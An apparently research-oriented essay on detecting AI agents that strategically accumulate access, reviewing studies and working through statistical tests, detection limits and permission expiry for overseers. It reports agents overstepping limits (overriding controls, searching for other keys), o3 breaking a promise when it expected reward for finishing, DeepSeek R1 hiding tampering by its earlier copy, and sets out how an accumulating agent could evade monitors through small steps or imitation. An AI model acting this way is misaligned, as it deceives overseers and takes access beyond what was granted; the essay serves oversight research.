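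The second central contrast keeps permission fixed and changes only whether the shortcut helps. Agents used an allowed shortcut in 17 runs when it was useful and in 1 when it wasn't, a fall of 7.6 percentage points. These runs test whether agents take broad access out of habit, because an agent that did so should have used the useless shortcut as well. Agents almost never did so here, although some smaller models in ToolPrivBench picked powerful tools before anything had gone wrong. The runs don't measure willingness to break rules, because using an allowed shortcut isn't overreach.

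Describing the stakes as critical had no effect on whether agents took extra access, but blocking a procedure had a large effect. This suggests that an overseer should look first at tasks where an agent's ordinary tools have failed.

The written records support the same conclusion. Three AI models coded the 86 cases from the agents' actions and ordinary messages, without using the agents' reasoning. A follow-up review, also done with AI models, found evidence in 83 cases that the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 78 of those 83, the agent's messages connected the shortcut to the task. In 74 it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting. The other three cases look like false alarms. Two came from commands that only read a file but contained a word the detector associated with writing.

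These records support task-bound overreach, not strategic accumulation. They can't rule out accumulation, because an agent collecting access for later would also have a good reason to mention its present job. The task with hidden notes is a better test, because its shortcut is useful only in future sessions. Three other tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts, which leaves at most 13 for the remaining four, including this one. But the agent had an approved way to leave notes for the next day, so it had little need to hide any.

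The averages combine very different rates across models. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models together. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

A small follow-up tried to change the two Gemini models' behaviour on the three worst tasks. With the official route blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers added an approved way to report the obstacle, which counted as finishing the job, the number fell to 4. In Ward's terms, the agent now had another action that led to an accepted result, and it usually preferred it. But a plain reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy also cut the number to 4, without changing what counted as finishing, so the models may have needed only a clearer rule. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode the maintenance control, completed the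 job and then filed a report about the obstacle.

Another 2026 study, by Mia Hopman and colleagues, looked for scheming in realistic situations where agents could preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. It defined scheming as covertly pursuing a misaligned goal, which excluded agents that took a shortcut openly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who compare their own work with this study, report that scheming rates were low under realistic conditions but very sensitive to prompt text that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. An overseer who finds an agent collecting access should therefore read its instructions before drawing conclusions about the model.

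### How much behaviour depends on strategic considerations

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings, varying twelve features of the situation independently, and collected 628,653 runs. The settings gave models a chance to act against their users' wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI or by marking a security alert as spam. The settings mostly involve messages and reports rather than permissions, so they are only indirectly relevant to access.

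The researchers called six of the features strategic, because they should matter to an agent that was pursuing a goal:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether its goals conflicted with those of the people around it
- whether it faced replacement or restriction
- whether people would review its actions
- whether the forbidden action would work
- whether its reasoning was private

The six non-strategic features included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, advice on whether to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date.

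For each model *M* and setting *E*, they estimated the probability of a forbidden action with a logistic regression:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂))).

Here *b* sets the starting rate for that model and setting, and each *c* is the effect of one feature *F*. Adding a feature multiplies the odds of misbehavior by a fixed amount. For instance, a goal conflict multiplied them by roughly 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs without the conflict, its odds would rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a rate of 14%. If it misbehaved in half of its runs, the rate would rise to 60%.

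To compare the two groups of features, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much better the equation fitted the data with the strategic features alone (*A*), with the non-strategic features alone (*B*), and with all twelve (*C*). The strategic share is

(*A* − *B* + *C*)/2*C*.

Suppose the improvement is 60 with the strategic features alone, 50 with the other features alone, and 100 with both. The strategic features add 60 if they go into the equation first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they go in last. The average is 55 out of 100, so the strategic share is 55%. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with clear enough results, and the researchers found no trend with capability.

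Strategic features accounted for about half of the explained variation in behaviour, which does not mean that about half of the forbidden actions had a strategic motive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that a different list of features would have given a different split. Strategic features can also affect behaviour for ordinary reasons. In one setting, goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models, which failed to send an urgent email their user had asked for. Transcripts showed that the models often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a tense situation.

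The equation may also miss some strategic behaviour, because it adds up the effects of separate features and has no terms for combinations. For example, whether people will review its actions should matter much more to a planning agent if it has a goal they would object to.

The feature closest to Ward's test is whether the forbidden action would work. An agent that hides a message to influence a decision should be less likely to hide it if the decision has already gone the other way. This feature had only small effects, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences weren't strongly driving the models' behaviour.

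This seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, where models almost never took a shortcut once it was made useless. Both results could hold if models respond to what helps with their assigned task, but much less to what would serve some interest of their own. That would favour overreach over accumulation as an explanation. Alternatively, the models may not have noticed whether an action would work. In *Instrumental Choices* the tools themselves determined whether a shortcut helped, while Järviniemi and colleagues say that their cues about whether an action would work tended to be subtle, and that they don't know how well the models understood them.

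Another experiment fits the view that models do little for the sake of outcomes beyond the task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and found that each model's choices formed a consistent ranking. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. These writing tasks are very different from requests for access, but the result is a reason not to infer what an agent will act on from what it says it prefers.

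### Changing what a model believes

Most of these experiments alter the prompt or the files an agent can see, and a capable model may notice this and work out what the experimenter wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the model's beliefs before the test starts. They tested whether models do what their users and developers intend or whatever they think the grader, the program that scores them, will reward. The two usually coincide, so ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them.

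The researchers generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Neither set of documents showed an AI acting on this information. The researchers then gave both copies the same test, with nothing in the prompt about what the grader rewards or what leadership wants.

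In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had received safety training, so these aren't rates for a released model.

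This result makes any test in which an agent shows restraint harder to interpret. The copy that kept its promise 91% of the time had no fixed respect for the rule, and the other copy, which had learned different facts, usually broke the same promise. An overseer who saw only the first copy's runs would have thought it looked trustworthy. An agent that declines broad access because it expects a reward for declining may behave differently when it thinks only the finished report counts.

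An early version of the method failed because it taught the model what only one party wanted, and the model assumed that the others wanted it too. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore always teach the model that two parties want conflicting things.

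They suggest the same method could measure other tendencies that are hard to test because models recognise the test. But the method takes a lot of adjustment and has worked mainly on short programming tasks. In more complicated settings, models don't always recall the new beliefs. A model that noticed the artificial beliefs might also hide its reaction to them.

### When the agent suspects a test

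If agents behave better when they think they are in a test, the low rates in these experiments underestimate the rates in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they think about whether they are in one while working.

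In some experiments, agents rarely mention being in a test. A search of the *Instrumental Choices* transcripts found 11 clear remarks about it, in 0.65% of runs, and ten of those runs contained no shortcut. The search would have missed agents that suspected a test without saying so. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026 study) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

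Evidence is mixed on how much suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the rest. However, the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways. In one case, the model's reasoning included the remark that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, but the model then carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes some experiments in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, and another in which adding or removing remarks about a test had little effect on its answers.

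Comparing two versions of a task offers some protection against distortion from agents suspecting a test, as long as they are equally suspicious of both versions. Suppose agents take a shortcut in 20% of runs when they need it and 4% when they don't, but never when they suspect a test. If they suspect one in half of all runs, the experimenter sees rates of 10% and 2%. The gap is smaller, but the first rate is still five times the second. If they suspect a test in 80% of the runs where they need the shortcut and only 20% of the runs where they don't, the experimenter sees 4% and 3.2%, and the measured effect almost disappears.

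Agents may suspect a test more in some experimental conditions than in others. Järviniemi and colleagues found that several of their strategic features, including goal conflict, changed how often Claude 4.5 models remarked on being in a test, at most about doubling the odds. The features that should reveal a strategic agent can therefore also make it suspect that it is being tested.

### Short tasks give an agent little to save access for

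The experiments are also short. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave each agent a single job and then discarded the machine. With no later tasks, an agent inclined to accumulate access would behave like one that wasn't. A low rate of accumulation in such a test is therefore very weak evidence about an agent that will work for a year.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 dealt with what an agent is authorized to do. According to the survey, permissions granted for one purpose can gradually spread to other purposes, and agents that handle separate tasks avoid this only because their permissions reset each time. Most test environments reset in the same way.

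SysAdmin was better in this respect, because an agent that gained access in its first task could use it in the next nine. If agents were saving access for later, they should have taken less towards the end of the list. But every run used the same ten tasks in the same order, so a drop could have come either from having fewer tasks left or from the last few tasks themselves. Shuffling the order would be an easy improvement.

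### A test of whether lasting access matters

None of these experiments changes only whether access outlasts the task. A test that did would bear directly on strategic accumulation.

The furniture wholesaler could run this test with a report that needs two database tables. The agent can ask for access to those two, or wait a little longer for access to the whole database, though the extra access would not improve the report. In half of the runs, all permissions end when the report is finished, and in the other half they last two months. In every run, the agent knows that eight more tasks are coming.

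A difference between the two halves could still have an innocent cause. An agent that learns that permissions last two months may infer that the company is relaxed about access and so ask for more, much as Højmark's models inferred one party's wishes from another's. The experimenter can control for this by also varying the later tasks, so that in some runs they require other parts of the database and in the rest they require only the same two tables. The figures below are invented to show how the results might look.

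| | Later tasks need more of the database | Later tasks need only the two tables |
|---|---|---|
| Access lasts two months | 9% ask for everything | 6% ask for everything |
| Access ends with the report | 4% ask for everything | 4% ask for everything |

Lasting access raises requests by 2 percentage points when the later tasks need only the two tables, and by 5 points when they need more. The 2-point increase can't be due to the extra access being useful later, so only the remaining 3 points are evidence of accumulation.

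The test would need many runs because the behaviour is rare. If agents asked for everything in 4% of runs when lasting access was useful and in 2% of the others, an experimenter would need about 1,900 runs of each of the four kinds for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number would be higher still because runs that share a model or a task resemble one another. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, at least for short tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost around $300, so 7,600 similar runs would cost less than $1,500.

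An experimenter worried that agents will suspect a test could put the key information in training documents instead of the prompt. One copy of the model would be trained on documents in which the company's permissions expire after each task, and another on documents in which they last. Whether the information is in the prompt or the training documents, the experimenter would need to check that the agents learned it, since an agent that overlooks the expiry date will treat all four situations alike. This check should come after the agent has made its request, because asking about expiry dates beforehand would reveal what the experiment is about.

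## What request patterns over time can show

The overseer of a working agent usually has only a log of the agent's requests, people's replies, and the permissions the agent still holds, and can rarely rerun a week with one detail changed. An agent that plans ahead should favour access that lasts and serves many later tasks, so its log might look different from a careless agent's, but every sign of planning also has an ordinary explanation.

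### Six signals and their innocent causes

| Signal | Innocent cause | What would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Access unrelated to the task | The agent misread a vague request | Whether it still asks after the overseer has spelled out what the task can need and checked that it understood |
| Preference for lasting or transferable access | The long-lived option is the default, or common engineering advice | Whether the preference fades when no later task could use the access |
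| Refusal of a sufficient narrower offer | The agent doubts that the narrower access will work | Whether it still wants the broad access after the narrow access has worked |
| Failure to return unused access | Nobody asked for it back, or the agent has no means of returning it | Which permissions it keeps once it has an easy way to release them and a reminder to do so |
| Requests not preceded by failure | Habit, or a difficulty that the agent foresaw | Whether the difficulty turns up, and whether the agent also asks when the access has no later use |
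| Requests aimed at lenient approvers | Lenient approvers reply faster | Whether it still seeks them out when everyone replies equally fast |

Most of these checks require the overseer to change something, because the log alone is consistent with both incidental growth and deliberate access-seeking. The checks also rule out different explanations. For example, an agent that requests access when nothing has failed is unlikely to be reacting to a broken tool, but it could still be acting out of habit.

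A signal is weaker evidence of strategy if the same model often produces it without any plan. In ToolPrivBench's short runs, Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 chose a needlessly lasting tool in 52.7% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a strategic version of each model always took the lasting option, seeing that choice would multiply the odds of strategy over ordinary behaviour by about 15 for Claude, but by less than 2 for MiniMax.

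Unreturned access is a weak signal of deliberate access-seeking in most current systems. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose leasing permissions to agents, note that existing tools don't give an agent a reliable way to return a permission. People also leave grants open. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported failures, describes permissions that remain available after the original conditions have changed. In 28 of 44 such incidents, more autonomous agents carried access from one task into later ones that the user's grant hadn't covered.

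Approvers differ enough in leniency for an agent to choose between them. In a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission at all. To tell whether an agent prefers lenient approvers, an overseer has to count all its requests, including refused ones, because counting only granted permissions will make it seem to prefer them even when it doesn't. If an agent sends 100 unneeded requests to each of two people, and one approves 97% and the other 60%, the lenient approver will account for 62% of the unneeded access even though the agent treated both the same.

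### How much one sighting is worth

Suppose 1% of agents are strategically accumulating access, and a signal appears in 60% of their requests and 20% of other agents' requests. A strategic agent's request is three times as likely to show the signal, so each time the signal appears, it triples the odds that the agent is strategic.

The odds start at 1 to 99. One sighting raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. If the sightings are independent, each further one triples the odds again, and the probability reaches 8% after two, 21% after three, 45% after four and 71% after five.

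The same result is easier to picture with 100,000 agents, of which 1,000 are strategic. About 78 of the strategic agents would show the signal in all five requests (1,000 × 0.6⁵), and so would about 32 of the other 99,000 (99,000 × 0.2⁵). An overseer who accused all of these roughly 110 agents would be wrong about approximately 32 of them.

The 71% figure also holds only if the agent made no other requests. Each request without the signal halves the odds that the agent is strategic, because the signal is missing from 40% of strategic agents' requests and 80% of other agents' requests. If five of the agent's ten requests showed the signal, the probability would be about 7%, and an overseer who counted only those five would overestimate it tenfold.

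Computer security has long had the same difficulty. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that a system for detecting break-ins needs an extremely low false-alarm rate because break-ins are a very small share of the events it examines. More than twenty years later, most machine-learning detectors still raised a false alarm for around one harmless event in a hundred. If one request in 10,000 belonged to a strategic plan, a detector with that rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case, even if it caught every real case.

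### Why sightings are rarely independent

Multiplying the odds by three for each request for lasting access is correct only if one request from an innocent agent doesn't change the probability that it will make another. That assumption fails when an innocent agent asks out of habit, because it will probably ask again.

Suppose that one honest agent in ten has a habit that produces the signal in 90% of its requests, and that the rest show it in about 12%. The average for honest agents is still 20%, so the probability of strategy after one sighting is still 3%. But 5.9% of honest agents, nearly all of them with the habit, would now show the signal five times in a row, compared with 7.8% of strategic agents. The probability of strategy after five sightings is then about 1.3% instead of 71%. This is lower than after one sighting because an agent with the habit is more likely to show the signal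 five times in a row than a strategic agent, which shows it in only 60% of its requests.

Watching more agents doesn't necessarily help. Five agents that run on the same model are likely to share its habits, and five that use the same broken tool will all start asking for another one. The overseer would do better to look for signals with different innocent causes. If an agent asks for lasting access, turns down a narrower offer it has already tried, and resubmits its request when the request goes to a strict approver, its behavior is harder to explain by one habit than if it had asked for lasting access three times.

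Courts have made serious mistakes with this kind of evidence. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, reviews cases in which an unusual number of patients died in the care of one nurse or doctor. A Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murder after hearing that the chance of so many deaths on her shifts was 1 in 342 million. A criminologist had multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital where she had worked, to get this number. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. According to the report, the real figure may have been as high as 1 in 25. She was acquitted at a retrial in 2010.

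An overseer could easily repeat the criminologist's error by multiplying an agent's weekly p-values together. An agent with average requests gets a p-value of about one half each week, so after 20 weeks the product is about one in a million.

Two of the review's other lessons apply to agents. When deaths rose on an English ward for newborns, a statistician worked out the date the rise began, and a doctor recognised it as the day the hospital had switched its supplier of milk formula. An overseer whose agent suddenly starts asking for more access should check whether the company's other agents did so on the same day. Once hospital officials suspected de Berk, they also went looking for suspicious deaths among those on her shifts. To guard against this with agents, an overseer can have someone judge whether each request was necessary without knowing which agent made it.

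### Small excesses over many requests

A patient agent might avoid requests that stand out and instead ask for slightly too much each time. The overseer could still notice that the agent's average request was too large, but the smaller the excess, the longer this would take.

Let *x* be the amount of unneeded access in one request, counted for example in database tables. Honest agents also ask for some slack, so let their average be *m*, and let *s* be the noise, the standard deviation from one request to the next. The overseer wants to know whether a particular agent's average is *m* or *m* + *d*. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a request for *x* changes the logarithm of the odds by

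*d*(*x* − *m* − *d*/2)/*s*².

For an agent that really does ask for *d* too much, *x* averages *m* + *d*, so each request adds *d*²/2*s*² on average.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed adding up this evidence after each observation and stopping as soon as there is enough. To keep the chance of accusing an honest agent near *a*, the overseer waits until the total reaches about ln(1/*a*). Dividing this by the average gain per request gives the number of requests needed:

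*n* ≈ 2*s*² ln(1/*a*)/*d*².

By then the agent has collected *n* × *d* units of excess, which equals 2*s*² ln(1/*a*)/*d*. Halving *d* quadruples the number of requests and doubles the total excess. The table uses invented values of *s* = 2 and *a* = 0.01.

| Excess per request (*d*) | Requests before detection | Excess collected by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 147 | 74 |
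| 0.25 | 589 | 147 |

The furniture wholesaler's agent made five requests in twelve weeks. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to detect an average excess of one table per request, and nearly seven years to detect an average of half a table.

Wald's method is already efficient. A test with a fixed number of requests would need about 87 to detect an excess of 1 with a 1% chance of each kind of error. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) calculates that Wald's method cuts the average number of observations by 36% to 75%, with larger reductions when the test must be more reliable.

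The formula is also optimistic because it assumes the overseer knows *d*. If they set up the test to detect an excess of 1 and the agent's real excess is 0.5, the evidence from each request averages zero. The total then moves up and down at random, and the test is as likely to clear the agent as to flag it. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) notes that when the assumptions are far enough from the truth, a sequential test can need more observations than a fixed-length test.

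The overseer's confidence also depends on how common such an excess is, so an error rate of 1% doesn't mean 99% confidence. If only one agent in a hundred has such an excess, evidence that favours it by 100 to 1 brings the probability to about 50%. Reaching 99% takes evidence of about 10,000 to 1, which doubles the number of requests needed to 74 when *d* is 1.

### How small the steps can usefully get

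An agent can't keep collecting access in small steps forever, although the formula implies that it could collect any amount if the steps were small enough. Long monitoring produces occasional false alarms, and one of them will eventually flag the agent too.

In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) worked out how much damage an adversary can do before an overseer detects it. The overseer doesn't know when the unusual behaviour will begin, so it keeps a running total of evidence, with a minimum of zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level. It chooses that level so that false alarms occur on average once every γ units of time. The adversary knows γ and chooses how far to depart from normal behaviour. The damage is the size of the departure multiplied by the time until the alarm.

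The table applies their formulas with *s* = 2 and one false alarm per 1,000 requests, treating requests as a continuous flow. These values are again illustrative, and the overseer still knows *d*.

| Excess per request (*d*) | Average requests before an alarm | Excess collected by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 193 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 431 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 627 | 31 |

Steps smaller than about a quarter of a unit no longer benefit the adversary, because the alarm comes almost as soon as it would for an honest agent. In general, the adversary's best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, where γ is the average time between false alarms, and the most damage it can do grows in proportion to √γ. If the overseer makes false alarms 100 times rarer, a patient agent can do roughly ten times as much damage. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert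 Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) finds the same scaling for separate observations, which are closer to an agent's requests.

At the bottom of the table, the overseer also can't conclude much from an alarm, because an honest agent sets one off every 1,000 requests and the accumulating agent sets one off every 627.

### Why a steady excess isn't proof of strategy

Even a perfect test would show only that an agent asks for more access than honest agents do on average. A learned habit of over-asking would produce the same result, and so would a task that needs more access than the overseer thinks. The habit would probably produce a steadier excess than a plan to gain access, since a planning agent should ask for less when it has little work left.

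The last possibility is serious because the overseer has to estimate what each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested programs that predict the necessary permissions from a description of an office task. A small model trained for the purpose included an unneeded permission in 23% of tasks and left out a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, included an unneeded permission in 42% and left out a necessary one in 11%. An agent that asked for exactly the right permissions would appear to overreach whenever the program had left one out.

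If such errors averaged out to zero, they would only add noise, and the overseer would need more requests. But if the overseer's estimate of the honest average is half a table too low, every honest agent has an apparent excess of 0.5. An overseer using a test designed to detect that amount will accuse them all after about 147 requests each, and collecting more data will only make the overseer more confident in the mistake. Comparing the agent with others that do the same job helps, because an error in the estimate affects all of them equally, but it doesn't help with a habit they share.

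### Letting access expire

An overseer can limit how much access an agent accumulates without deciding why the agent wanted it. Suppose every permission expires after the agent makes *L* more requests. The agent then holds only what it gained from its last *L* requests. Each of those added about *d* more access than an honest agent's request would have, so the total excess levels off near *L* × *d*, on top of the slack an honest agent would also have.

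If *L* is 10, an agent that takes one extra unit per request holds about 10 extra units, however long it works, and one that takes half a unit holds about 5. Under detection alone, the first agent would have collected 37 extra units before the overseer noticed, and the second 74. Expiry therefore reverses the advantage of taking small steps.

The agent can ask again. To keep 74 extra units when *L* is 10, it would have to gain or renew an average of 7.4 with every request, and a single request of that size would usually give the overseer enough evidence to act. This limit works only if the overseer counts renewals as requests and somebody actually considers them. If people approve renewals as routinely as they approve other prompts, the permission is permanent in practice.

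*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends the same general approach, in which sensitive access begins when a task needs it and ends with the task, without a person having to revoke it. Parkinson and colleagues test their pricing scheme in a simulation. An agent summarising public bug reports reads a malicious instruction and starts requesting access to another private code repository every minute. The running charge for the access it holds rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository, and the agent can't afford a ninth. The owner then sees one request for 22 private repositories in the middle of a routine summary. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight, more than 40 minutes before their leases would have ended.

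The controls in this simulation work whether the agent is following an attacker's instructions, a habit or a plan of its own. They limit how much access an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can still do harm with brief access, for example by copying a customer list in seconds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access blocks future reads but can't recall information the agent has already passed on. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues have the system record what kinds of data an agent has handled and keep that record after the agent's access ends. An agent that has read private code then can't publish anything in the same session. They also recommend separate approval for each use of a permission if its misuse would be irreversible.

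Expiring permissions may also cause some of the behaviour they are meant to limit. A permission that ends mid-task looks to the agent like a failed tool, and in Parkinson and colleagues' rerun of ToolPrivBench, failures were the main reason two small models turned to powerful tools. An overseer can reduce this by telling the agent when its access will end and making a narrow renewal easy.

### Whether motive still matters

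If expiry limits every agent's access, an overseer might reasonably ask why motive matters at all. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code similarly blocks a dangerous action whether it comes from a mistake or from misalignment. The check doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

This objection seems largely right for access that is easy to withdraw and slow to cause damage. If an agent's permission to read the returns table ends on Friday, an overseer gains little from months of statistics on why the agent wanted it.

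An agent's motive helps to predict what it will do when somebody refuses it access. An agent that misjudged what the task needed should accept a narrower permission and finish. One that is determined to complete the task may look for a way around the refusal, but it has no reason to continue once the task is done. An agent that wants the access for later still has a reason to seek it after the task is done, through any route that the limits don't cover.

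Refusals are therefore more informative than approvals, though repeated attempts alone are weak evidence of deliberate access-seeking. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests software that blocks agents' calls when they break a policy. The small model Qwen3.5-2B tried each blocked action about 1.9 times without an explanation and 1.4 times when told what was missing. Across all five models, explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of blocked actions that agents went on to complete properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Agents sometimes persisted because they didn't know why the call had failed. An overseer who wants to learn from a refusal should explain it and offer an alternative that is sufficient for the task.

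An agent that finds another route to access may also just be trying to finish its task. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent got a login error during a task and searched settings files for other access keys instead of asking. Anthropic blocks such searches because the keys may belong to different work, but it attributes its internal incidents to overeagerness. The agent's behavior after the task ends would be better evidence of accumulation than how hard it tried to finish.

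Anthropic's system calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This is a sensible safety measure, but the number of refusals is weak evidence that an agent is deliberately seeking access. The system wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an honest agent would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions. Three wrong refusals in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but an agent that retries a harmless action will often be wrongly blocked again for the same reason.

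### An agent that imitates drift

A strategic agent that understood this could imitate an honest agent's requests by asking for the usual amount, waiting until a tool had failed, and giving the usual reason. If its requests have exactly the same statistical pattern as an honest agent's, every request is equally likely under both explanations, so *d* is zero and no number of requests will tell the two explanations apart.

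An agent that seeks access deliberately may not find it difficult to make its requests look like incidental growth. If it runs on the same model as the agents around it, it already tends to make the same requests they do, and it can keep doing so except on the few occasions when a particular permission matters. It may not need to request anything. If people grant broad roles and forget to revoke them, an agent can accumulate access just by not mentioning that it still has those roles, and the log will contain no request to examine.

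Imitating honest agents limits what an agent can take. Suppose honest agents request an average of 3.6 tables they don't use. An imitator has to stay near 3.6 too, but it can choose which tables those are and may include the payroll every time. The overseer could then compare which tables go unused as well as how many. To pass that comparison too, the imitator would have to request the payroll no more often than honest agents do. It would then have no more access than honest agents get by accident, though it might still intend to misuse that access.

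How much excess access an imitator can hide therefore depends on how loosely permissions are ordinarily assigned. Clearer task descriptions and narrower default roles would reduce the honest slack *m*, so an agent could hold less without standing out. They would probably also reduce the noise *s*. In the earlier example, if *s* fell from 2 to 1, detecting an excess of one unit would take 9 requests instead of 37.

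## What an agent's reasons and internal states can show

An agent that imitates the requests of the agents around it still has to give a reason for each request, and many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. An overseer can read both, and the model's developer can also examine the calculations inside the model.

### What a justification adds to a request

A reason is useful to the overseer if it contains a claim that could turn out to be false. When the wholesaler's agent writes that the report needs the returns table, the database engineer can run the report without the table and check whether the totals are wrong. If they are, the agent needs the access and there is no motive to investigate. If the totals are right, the agent has either made a mistake or knowingly given a false reason, and the engineer knows which claim to ask about.

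| Reason the agent gives | How to check it | What remains open if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The report needs the returns table | Run the report without it | Very little |
| The correction tool timed out | Read the tool's log | Whether a second try would have worked |
| The manager asked about the northern region | Ask the manager | Whether the answer requires everybody's calendar |
| Keys without expiry dates are standard practice | Read the company's guidance | Whether the agent also wants the key to outlast a review |
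| The access may be needed later | Ask which task needs it, and when | Almost everything |

The last reason can't be disproved until the agent names a task, because almost any table might be useful one day. Read literally, it is also an admission of strategic accumulation, since the agent is asking for access its present task doesn't need. But an agent hiding such a plan would be unlikely to write it. The agent is more probably repeating what engineers write in such requests, or planning ahead openly on its employer's behalf.

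An agent that wants access for later can still give a fluent, true reason for requesting a permission, because it may also need the permission for its current task and can mention only that use. Suppose honest agents give a false reason in 5% of requests, through error, and agents that want access for later do so in 10%. A false reason then doubles the odds that the agent wants access for later, but a true one lowers them by only about 5%, so checking reasons is worthwhile mainly for finding false ones.

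### Stated reasons and measured causes

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz compared the reasons a model gave for an action with the causes they could measure. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's fundraising email to investors. One of the company's files showed that its main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email.

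In one version, the model had to attach a justification whenever it changed the email. When it warned the investors, it cited protecting them in 100% of runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. The researchers then changed the file to remove one possible cause at a time. The rate of warnings fell from 65% to 54% when the file stated that investors faced no risk, to 56% when it included an assessment that the business was lawful, and to 35% when it described surveillance of vehicles instead of people. The ethical content had the largest effect, although the model cited it least often of the three. The model's explanation matched these results better when the researchers made it rank its motives, because it then ranked human rights first most often.

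Some causes had a clear effect only after the researchers removed others. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed the original rate (65% to 59%), but it lowered the rate from 19% to 3% once they had removed several other reasons for concern.

### How investigators test for a motive

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model misbehaved. In *Model Incrimination* (2026), Singh and Kroiz, with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, describe a method for it and try it in six settings where models did something worrying. The investigator first reads the model's written reasoning from many runs and lists the explanations that would fit. Each explanation should predict something that the others don't. The investigator then changes one feature of the situation, runs the model again many times, and sees which predictions hold. The investigator can't check the true motive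 directly, so they rely on agreement between tests with different weaknesses.

Reading an agent's reasoning comes first because it can reveal explanations that an overseer would never have listed. In one of Singh and Kroiz's tests, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had secretly made an exam easier so that nobody could assess the model for use in weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. Its reasoning often included the thought that it was the same model and should therefore be consistent. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee with the same concern about weapons, R1 hid the tampering in only 7.4% of runs, so an objection to weapons alone doesn't explain the higher rate. Similarly, an agent that works for months and reads its own old notes might keep asking for the whole database because an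 earlier session did, which is neither a considered plan nor quite a habit learned in training.

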